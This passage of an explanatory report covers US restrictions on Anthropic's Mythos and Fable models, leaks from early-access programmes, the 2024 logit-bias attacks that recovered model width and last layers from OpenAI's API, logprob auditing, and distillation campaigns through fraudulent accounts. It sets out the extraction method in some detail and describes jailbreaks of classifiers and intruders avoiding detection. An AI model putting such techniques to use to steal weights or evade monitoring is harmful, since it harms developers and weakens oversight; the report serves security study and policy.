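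Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. The settlement inconvenienced ordinary programmers, because the new classifier raised more false alarms, as Anthropic acknowledged. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the company had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke those commitments.

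Even without a licence requirement, Anthropic restored Mythos to only some of its previous users. It continued to "coordinate with the government" on readmitting the remaining members of Project Glasswing in the United States and abroad.

### Rating a jailbreak

Anthropic argued that the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, which left governments without a standard for when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale with four criteria.

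| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | It could significantly speed up even experts |
| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

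People could score Amazon's bypass on this scale and still disagree. On Anthropic's evidence, it scores very low for capability gain. But if the technique was little more than a request to read code and fix it, it probably took little skill and would score high for ease. The June proposal had no rule for combining the four scores. The capability-gain score also depends on what other models can do at the time, so a developer could defend a weak safeguard by pointing to a competitor's.

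For the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promised to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirmed the severity. It also opened a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable, and began setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock.

Anthropic also promised government testers more early access. When a new model significantly advances abilities that matter to national security, they will get the model and its safeguards before a broad release, along with computing power and help from Anthropic's engineers. Government testers had already worked on Fable's safeguards before its launch, but that did not prevent the order.

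### The executive order and GPT-5.6

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed an executive order on the release of advanced models. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that the order gave officials until 1 August to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" received it, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing or preclearance.

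In late June, before the framework was in place, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next release, GPT-5.6, to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. There were 20 partners, according to Quartz (2026), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI complied, but in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* it objected to making the process permanent, saying that this kept the best tools from cyber defenders and other users who needed them. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

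Until then, OpenAI and Anthropic had chosen their own early customers. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republished CNBC report, cites two people who said the government now made that choice, though a White House official denied that the government gave approvals. Kessler told the House committee that companies knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

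Officials completed the framework in August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models, which nobody can withdraw after release. During the 30-day review, the developer must limit its employees' access to the model and log who uses it. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still secret in mid-October.

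The administration had also asked developers not to share unreleased models with Britain's AI Security Institute, whose testers had found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. It reversed that request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

In November BIS issued a rule on remote access to computing power rather than to AI models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre operator can find out where a corporate customer has its headquarters much more easily than Anthropic could find out the nationality of every Fable user.

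### Criticism and defence

The main argument for the June order is that months of public rulemaking would have been far too slow if the bypass had given access to Mythos's full abilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued days before the order that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a hostile account from a left-leaning think tank, accepts that another administration might have acted similarly.

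Its objection, which the free-market R Street Institute shares, is that the government introduced the licensing system that the executive order had disclaimed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) adds that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June asking what standard he had applied, whether other models had the same ability, and what would persuade him to lift the order.

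Some critics suspected the order was retaliation. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the government had blacklisted the company, and the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. The limits on GPT-5.6 two weeks later weaken this suspicion, though OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received a legal order with criminal penalties.

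The order also cut off people who used the models for defence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift it. European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch", and a Japanese laboratory advertised its own model as free of "the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare.

Nationality was a poor test of who would misuse the models. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order exactly as Lutnick wrote it, a hospital's security team in Toronto would have lost access while an American criminal kept it. A foreign intelligence service could still have gotten in through a stolen American account or a proxy reseller with accounts in American names.

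## Leaks from early access programmes

Limiting a model to approved users protects it only if none of them, and nobody who works for them, shares their access. On 7 April 2026, two months before the export order, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first of its Mythos models, and said it had no plans to release it to the public. Only members of Project Glasswing and a few others, such as contractors who tested the model, were supposed to have access.

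### Who could use Mythos Preview

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven outside partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access to the model. Many of the partners had already been using it for several weeks.

Partners were to use the model for defensive work on their own software and on open-source code, including penetration testing and looking for flaws in compiled programs. Anthropic paid for up to $100 million of their usage. After that, the price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, two and a half times the later price of Mythos 5. Partners reached the model through Anthropic's API or one of three cloud platforms, so none received the weights.

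Anthropic justified this arrangement as OpenAI justifies Daybreak, by arguing that defenders need a head start on attackers. Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models soon, and some might release theirs without safeguards. The developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted this argument in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. He noted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but thought extra time for trusted teams was "a reasonable trade-off".

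### What the partners found and fixed

Six weeks later Anthropic published an update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

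Fixing the flaws went much more slowly, especially in open-source software. Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model found 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587 were real but judged only 1,094 to be as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

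In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. Anthropic withheld details for the usual reason that publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but this means outsiders can't check the total of 10,000. There is some outside evidence that Mythos was ahead of its rivals in at least some security work. The UK AI Security Institute reported that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

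The low number of patches is the more serious problem for the case for early access. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public only nine weeks after it announced Glasswing. Software companies usually get 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes it, so a developer who learned of one in April could have followed that schedule and still not have fixed it by June. Fable's classifiers extended defenders' head start by blocking most security work, so the extra time depended partly on how well the classifiers worked.

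Anthropic nevertheless wanted many more defenders to have the model. On 2 June it announced it was admitting about 150 more organisations, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications, from more than 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on the software of most partners could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need tools this strong.

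### Unauthorised use from the first day

By then people outside the programme had also used Mythos Preview. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and used the model regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and on a person who asked not to be named. The group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The demonstration is strong evidence that they had the model. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, but nobody has confirmed this.

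The access came through a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models and employed a member of the forum. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The company had not confirmed details such as how broad the access was or how long it lasted, according to Hill in *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Slip Into Anthropic’s Mythos AI System*. The group reportedly still had access two days after Bloomberg's report, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*.

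Anthropic did not mention the incident or the investigation in its Glasswing updates of 22 May and 2 June. In June it made new members meet its security requirements before they got access. That may have been a response to the incident, but a rule for members would not have stopped a leak through one of Anthropic's own contractors.

The users do not appear to have attacked anyone. They gave the model harmless tasks such as building simple websites, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, but they reportedly avoided offensive work to escape detection. Monitoring for dangerous requests will miss an intruder who makes none, so the provider would have to notice that the wrong person was using the account. These users also gave a journalist a demonstration, which a group with worse intentions would have had no reason to do.

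David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random forum could get the model, China already had it. He offered no evidence beyond the ease of the leak. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, concluded more narrowly in SiliconANGLE's report that the controlled release had failed at its weakest link before anyone could test what the model might do in the wrong hands. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the forum had Mythos before CISA, the US agency that defends civilian government networks.

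### LLaMA, miqu and Sora

Early access had leaked before, and in two earlier cases people obtained the model itself.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights, under a non-commercial licence, to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry whose applications it approved case by case. About a week later someone posted the weights on a file-sharing network, and a link to them circulated on the message board 4chan. Meta acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended how it had released the model. It sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies or download tools, but these could not remove the copies people had already saved. Within days, programmers had the smallest version running on ordinary laptops.

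In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to ask how it had assessed the risk of such a leak. A month later, Meta made the question largely irrelevant by letting almost anyone, including most businesses, download the leaked model's successor, Llama 2.

In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model from the French company Mistral on Hugging Face, in a file called "miqu". People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's private models. Three days after the posting, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said on X that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed copy of an older model that Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2, and Mensch said it carried a watermark. A watermark can help a company trace a leaked file and may deter some employees from leaking, but it doesn't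 stop anyone from running the file. Mensch suggested on the model's Hugging Face page that the poster consider crediting Mistral, but did not demand that Hugging Face remove the model.

OpenAI had given hundreds of artists early access to Sora, its video generator. On 26 November 2024, some of them protested by putting up a web page that let anyone make videos using the artists' access. In an open letter, they accused OpenAI of using them for unpaid testing and publicity. After about three hours, OpenAI suspended early access for all the artists, including those who had taken no part. The public had used Sora during that time, but nobody had obtained a copy of it. OpenAI released a version to paying subscribers two weeks later.

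| Leak | What escaped | Who had legitimate access | How soon the provider noticed | Could the provider undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | Researchers approved case by case | Within days, once copies were public | No |
| miqu, 2024 | Weights, in compressed form | A few selected customers | Within three days of the posting | No |
| Sora, 2024 | Use | Hundreds of artists | Within about three hours | Yes, by suspending access |
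| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Use | About 50 organisations, probably with thousands of staff, plus contractors | No public sign that it noticed before Bloomberg's report, two weeks later | Yes, once it found the access |

The providers noticed the first three leaks quickly because the people responsible had made them public. The Mythos users kept quiet, and their access lasted at least two weeks. The size of the group did not reliably predict how much damage a leak would do. Mistral permanently lost control of a model it had shared with only a few early customers. OpenAI had given hundreds of testers access to Sora and lost control of it for an afternoon.

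### Why a provider can withdraw use but not weights

When a Glasswing partner sends a prompt, the model runs on servers that belong to Anthropic or a cloud company. Those servers check the partner's credentials before processing each request. If Anthropic cancels the credentials, the next request fails, and the partner has no copy of the model on its own machines to use instead.

Someone with the weights can run the model on their own hardware without contacting the developer's servers, so the developer can't restrict their use by changing checks on those servers. The weights are also easy to copy exactly. A website can remove one copy, or a court can order its removal, but anyone who kept another can post it again.

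Hosting also lets a provider withdraw access from individual customers. After the export order of June 2026, Cisco and Dragos, which protects industrial systems, could still use Mythos Preview, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). Meta could not withdraw access to LLaMA this way, and any new applicants it refused could download the leaked copy.

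This control limits what users can do. With the weights, a researcher can study a model's inner workings and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, and a company can keep its data on its own premises. Those are good reasons to share weights with a few trusted people, and they explain why Meta and Mistral did so. But a programme that shares weights has to prevent every leak, while one that only lets people use the model can tolerate some leaks if it finds them quickly.

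Cutting off a user does not take back what the user has already obtained. Glasswing partners typically found hundreds of serious flaws in about a month. If the people in the forum had spent their two weeks looking for flaws, they could have kept a list that stayed useful long after Anthropic closed the account, until developers had fixed every flaw on it. Anthropic could stop the leak of Mythos Preview, but whether the leak caused harm depended on what these users chose to do.

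### The chance of at least one leak

Lindner thought that a leak was bound to happen, and that it grew more likely with every member Anthropic added to "this elite group". A short calculation shows how fast the risk grows. Suppose that n organisations have access and that each has the same probability p of leaking during the programme. Each then has a probability 1 − p of not leaking. If the organisations are independent, meaning that a leak at one makes a leak at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that none of them leaks is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one leak is the remainder:

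1 − (1 − p)^n

The values of p below are invented, since nobody has measured the real one.

| Chance that each organisation leaks | 10 organisations | 50 organisations | 200 organisations | 1,000 organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% | Over 99.9% |

Glasswing grew from about 50 partners to about 200. If each partner had a 1% chance of leaking access, that growth would raise the chance of at least one leak from 39.5% to 86.6%. To keep the total risk at 10% with 200 partners, each partner's chance of leaking could be at most about 1 in 1,900. With 100,000 partners, which is well below the number of defenders Anthropic thinks will eventually need access, the limit would be about one in a million. No vetting process could guarantee that, so anyone running a programme on that scale has to assume that some access will leak.

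The assumption of independence is weakest where partners share a supplier. If all 200 partners relied on one contractor, and their 1% risk came entirely from that contractor, the chance of at least one leak would be 1% instead of the 86.6% in the table, but a leak would expose all 200. The average number of partners exposed is two in both cases. Glasswing lies between full independence and reliance on a single supplier, because its members use the same few cloud platforms and often the same security products.

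One leak can also affect the likelihood of another. A provider that discovers a leak will probably tighten its checks, but a publicised success may encourage others to try. Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing of Mythos had effectively set outsiders a challenge. If he is right, the marketing raised the risk for every partner at once.

The chance of a leak, p, also varies between real organisations. If 199 partners each had a 0.1% chance of leaking and one careless partner had a 20% chance, the overall risk would be about 34%, nearly double the 18.1% for 200 careful ones. A provider might therefore gain more from finding its riskiest partner than from making the others slightly safer. It also has to count everyone who can reach the model. Lindner estimated that perhaps thousands of people at the 50 organisations in the first Glasswing group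 had access, and the known leak came from a contractor outside that count.

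## What detailed API outputs revealed about model parameters

In March 2024, two research teams showed that paying customers could learn about the design of OpenAI's models, and in two cases recover part of the weights, from the numbers the API returned alongside the text. Customers didn't need stolen credentials or a special access tier. What they could learn depended on how much detail the API gave about each answer.

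### Logits and the last layer

Before a language model picks its next token, it scores every token in its vocabulary, which can contain 100,000 tokens. It then converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so someone who knows all the probabilities can work out the differences between logits but not the logits themselves. APIs that share this information usually return the logarithms of the probabilities, called logprobs, and only for the few most likely tokens.

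The model calculates the logits in its last layer, with a single multiplication:

logits = W h

Here h is the hidden vector, the list of numbers that the earlier layers produce from the prompt. W is a matrix of weights with one row for each token and one column for each entry in h. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies each entry in h by the matching weight in that token's row and adds up the results.

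The hidden vector h has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens. Meta's original LLaMA models had vocabularies of 32,000 tokens but hidden vectors of only 4,096 to 8,192 entries. The length of h, called the model's width, is a useful clue to the total number of parameters, and companies often keep it secret. Because W stays the same from prompt to prompt and only h changes, the smallest LLaMA model's 32,000 logits can vary in only 4,096 independent ways.

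### A model with five tokens

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden vector with two entries. The table shows its weights and the logits it calculates for three prompts.

| Token | Row of W | Prompt 1, h = (1, 2) | Prompt 2, h = (3, 1) | Prompt 3, h = (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| fish | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| bird | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 3 |
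| tree | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 3 |

An outsider who sees only the logits, not W or h, can still notice that the third column is the second minus the first. Any later prompt will also give a weighted sum of the first two columns, because any pair of numbers is a weighted sum of (1, 2) and (3, 1). If the five logits could vary freely, the outsider might need five columns before every later one was a weighted sum of those already seen. Here two are enough, so the outsider can conclude that h has two entries.

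A language model computes its logits by multiplying its final hidden vector h by a weight matrix W. If the columns of H are the hidden vectors for many prompts, the matrix of logits is WH. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that can be chosen so that none is a mixture of the others. The rank of WH can't exceed the length of h, and with enough varied prompts it equals that length.

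An outsider can recover W from the logits only up to an unknown transformation G, because (W G)(G⁻¹ h) = W h for any invertible square matrix G. For example, doubling every number in W and halving every number in h leaves the logits unchanged.

### What the two teams found

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) first tried the method on six open models whose widths they knew. Models round their numbers, so no column is a perfect mixture of the others. The team therefore measured how much each independent direction contributed to the logits and looked for a sudden drop. For Pythia-1.4B, which has a width of 2,048, the drop appeared only after they had collected more than 2,048 logit vectors, and it came almost exactly at the true width. Their estimates were within one of the true width for five of the six models. For GPT-2 Small they got 757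 instead of the official 768, and found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

The researchers knew of no commercial API that returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned logprobs for the five most likely tokens, but its logit bias setting also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. By combining the two features, the researchers could reconstruct the remaining logits. They tested five of OpenAI's models with the company's permission.

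| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right and asked the team not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The team also worked with OpenAI to compare the layers recovered from ada and babbage with the real ones, and the typical error was below 0.001 after allowing for the unknown transformation. According to one sentence in the paper, the full extraction worked on all five models, but the results table marks it as not carried out on the three models other than ada and babbage, to protect their weights. The team deleted the data afterwards.

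Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), at the University of Southern California, had independently found the same weakness. For *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they collected nearly 6,000 sets of token probabilities from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo. The drop that indicates the model's width came between 4,600 and 4,650. They thought the true width was probably 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two or sums of them, and corrupted answers would make a model look wider than it is. They put the cost at under $1,000, but their table estimates $2,724 for the method they used, which allows for slight variation in the API's outputs.

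Their figure is less certain than the widths OpenAI confirmed, because it relies on the assumptions that the model follows a design convention and that about 500 answers were faulty. They guessed that the model had about 7 billion parameters, because most known models of that width do. However, they noted that a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, can have many more parameters at the same width.

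### Why one layer is not a copy

Neither team recovered anything below the last layer. In the smallest LLaMA model, W contains 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, which is roughly 2% of the model's 7 billion parameters. The other layers turn a prompt into h, so someone who has only W has no h to multiply it by and can't produce an answer.

The method can't simply be repeated on the layers below, because the rank argument relies on the last step being a plain multiplication, and those layers include steps that aren't. In a blog post also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the Carlini team answers "Probably not" to whether the attack could be extended to a whole model.

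Even finding the unknown transformation of the last layer is impractical for a large model. In most models, the step before the last multiplication, by the matrix W, rescales the hidden vector to a fixed length, so all hidden vectors lie on a sphere. Multiplying by W stretches this sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse, whose shape would show how W stretches and rotates its input. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) recovered the ellipse of a model with one million parameters and a width of 64.

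With known methods, the computing time needed to fit the ellipse rises with the sixth power of the model's width, so doubling the width multiplies the time by 64. Collecting enough answers would cost over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. For the 70-billion-parameter model, fitting the ellipse would then take thousands of years on the researchers' 64 processors. They extrapolated this time from much smaller cases and offer it only as a rough guide.

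Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. They left open whether such attacks are a greater threat to developers than distillation, which produces a working model. Finlayson and colleagues argued in 2024 that knowing a model's width doesn't help a competitor improve its own model, because the training data and human feedback remain secret. They were more concerned that their method made full sets of token probabilities about 25 times cheaper to collect from gpt-3.5-turbo, because some forms of distillation use these probabilities.

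### How OpenAI and Google responded

The Carlini team thought of the attack in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. It warned the affected companies that December and gave them the usual 90 days to respond. Google then limited customers' ability to use logit bias and logprobs in the same request, and OpenAI did so on 3 March 2024. After OpenAI's change, the probabilities it returned no longer reflected any bias the customer had applied.

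These changes made the attack much more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic did not have to change anything, because it had never offered logit bias.

Each of the other defences the team considered would also have had a drawback. Removing logit bias would stop the attack, but developers use the setting to control what a model writes. A list of forbidden tokens could replace some of those uses. Adding random noise to the logits would hide the pattern but could make the answers less useful. A provider could also pad the last layer with meaningless extra dimensions, which would make the model look wider than it is without taking any function away from customers. In a demonstration, padding made GPT-2 Small appear to have a width of 1,024.

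### What auditors lost

Token probabilities also let outsiders check what a provider is serving. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that each model's logits occupy a distinct region of the space of possible logits, which identifies the model. If the probabilities change but the region stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden instruction or retrained only the earlier layers. If the region changes too, the provider has retrained the last layer or replaced the model. A developer could use the same test to check whether a rival was serving a stolen copy of its model, though a thief could defeat the test by training the copy a little further. Because of these uses, Finlayson and colleagues called the leak "more of a feature than a bug" and saw no need for providers to close it.

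Regulators and researchers test a model once and then assume that the API keeps serving the same one, so they need a way to detect changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a very cheap method. It repeatedly sends a model the letter "x", requests one token in reply, and tests whether the average logprobs have shifted. The paper compares this method with two that use only text, on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models.

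| Method | Detection score (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprobs of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Questions from an algebra test | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing samples of text | 0.670 | $146 |

The logprob method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Researchers used it to monitor 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three involved open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. The providers they contacted either did not reply or would not give details, so nobody has confirmed the changes. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware.

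An auditor without logprobs can still use the other methods, but they cost at least about a thousand times as much. One earlier project that tested five models four times a day ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Finlayson and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a provider share its model's ellipse with a trusted third party, which could then settle disputes about whether the model had produced a harmful answer. This would be impossible without logprobs, because the third party would need them to check the answer.

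Withholding token probabilities also affects developers, many of whom use them to estimate how confident a model is in an answer, for instance when classifying documents. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user asked whether there was another way to get a confidence score.

### What current APIs return

Access to token probabilities has become patchy. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues requested them from 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, and 164 (23%) returned them. Those 164 endpoints covered all of xAI's available models, several of OpenAI's, and many open-weight models.

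OpenAI's newest models mostly do not return token log probabilities (logprobs). According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers must not request logprobs when the model reasons before answering, which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always do. Customers can turn reasoning off for some smaller models in the family, but with earlier models, doing so did not always give full access to logprobs. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers reported that GPT-5.2 and some later models returned the chosen token's probability but produced a server error when asked for two or more alternatives.

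Google reversed its policy on logprobs within about a year. In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced logprobs on Google's cloud platform as a way to see why Gemini chose one word over another. Developers later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the feature had stopped working overnight on Gemini 3 and 3.1. When another developer, J_Kvt, asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* whether this was a fault, the reply on Google's forum was that it was intended for all models in the 3 series.

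Neither OpenAI's guide nor the reply on Google's forum gives a reason, so it would be wrong to assume that the 2024 papers caused these later restrictions. Protecting one layer would be a weak reason to take an easy check away from every auditor, especially since limiting logit bias had already made that layer much harder to recover. Making distillation harder would be a stronger reason. A provider could do that and still let vetted auditors run the check by giving token probabilities only to them, as a separate access tier.

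### What outsiders can still infer

Even a few logprobs can reveal how a provider runs its model. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues identified the number format a model used for its logits with a single API call. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a 32-bit format, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit one.

When an API returns less detail, estimates become rougher and more expensive. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) assumed an API that returns only the chosen token's logprob and has no logit bias, and they also measured response times. On 32 open models, their estimates of width were off by 23% on average, and four were exactly right. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, their estimates of the number of layers and of total parameters were off by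 about 53%, even when they already knew the width. For smaller models, the error was often over 100%.

Reaching a reasonable estimate of width took between 12 and 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 attack, typically about 400 billion. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $400,000 per model. The experiments did not include commercial models, and the part of the method that finds the width needs an API that returns at least some logprobs.

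A model's text output alone still gives some indication of its size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes a test of 1,400 obscure facts that a model can't work out and must have memorised. Each fact takes some capacity to store. A company's founding year, for example, takes about nine bits if there are about 500 possible years, because 2⁹ is 512. A model with more parameters can store more such facts, so researchers can estimate a model's size by comparing its score with those of open models of known size.

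*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) instead uses classic literature and religious texts, because nearly every large training set contains them. It estimates a model's minimum number of parameters from how accurately the model continues these texts. The estimates correctly ranked the larger and smaller models within companies' product lines. They also suggested that some developers greatly enlarged their models between generations, while others kept theirs below a fixed size. The true numbers could be much higher, since a model may have far more parameters than it needs to memorise famous books. Neither text-based method recovers any of the weights.

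## The campaigns to copy Claude, GPT and Gemini through fraudulent accounts

Developers can distil a model by training another model on the text of its answers, without its token probabilities, and any customer can collect that text. In 2026 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government all described attempts to collect it on a huge scale. They blamed most of these attempts on companies in China, where Anthropic does not sell access to Claude.

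### Seven months of accusations

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 12 February 2026, describes a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its reasoning trace, the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. Users normally see only a summary of this text. Google concluded from the range of questions that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the traces.

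Google blamed such attempts on researchers and private companies around the world, without naming any company or country. But in written testimony for a House hearing in April, Yusuf Mahmood cited Google's report when he stated that all the major US AI companies had accused Chinese companies.

OpenAI did name a company, DeepSeek, in a memo it sent to a House committee on the same day. DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model had startled the US industry in January 2025. According to the memo, which The News International quotes, people using accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, including third-party routers that hid the source of requests, and DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work. DeepSeek did not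 immediately respond to Reuters.

On 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax alone accounted for over 13 million. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

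On 23 April, White House science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios also accused mostly Chinese actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. He promised to share intelligence with US companies about the actors' methods.

In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger extraction campaign in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, dates the letter to 10 June and says the campaign ran between 22 April and 5 June. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* gives the total as 28.8 million exchanges.

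On 8 September, three US security agencies published the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

Two days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. The table gives the counts from all three of Anthropic's disclosures.

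| Disclosed | Company | Period of activity | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 |
| February | Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million |
| February | MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million |
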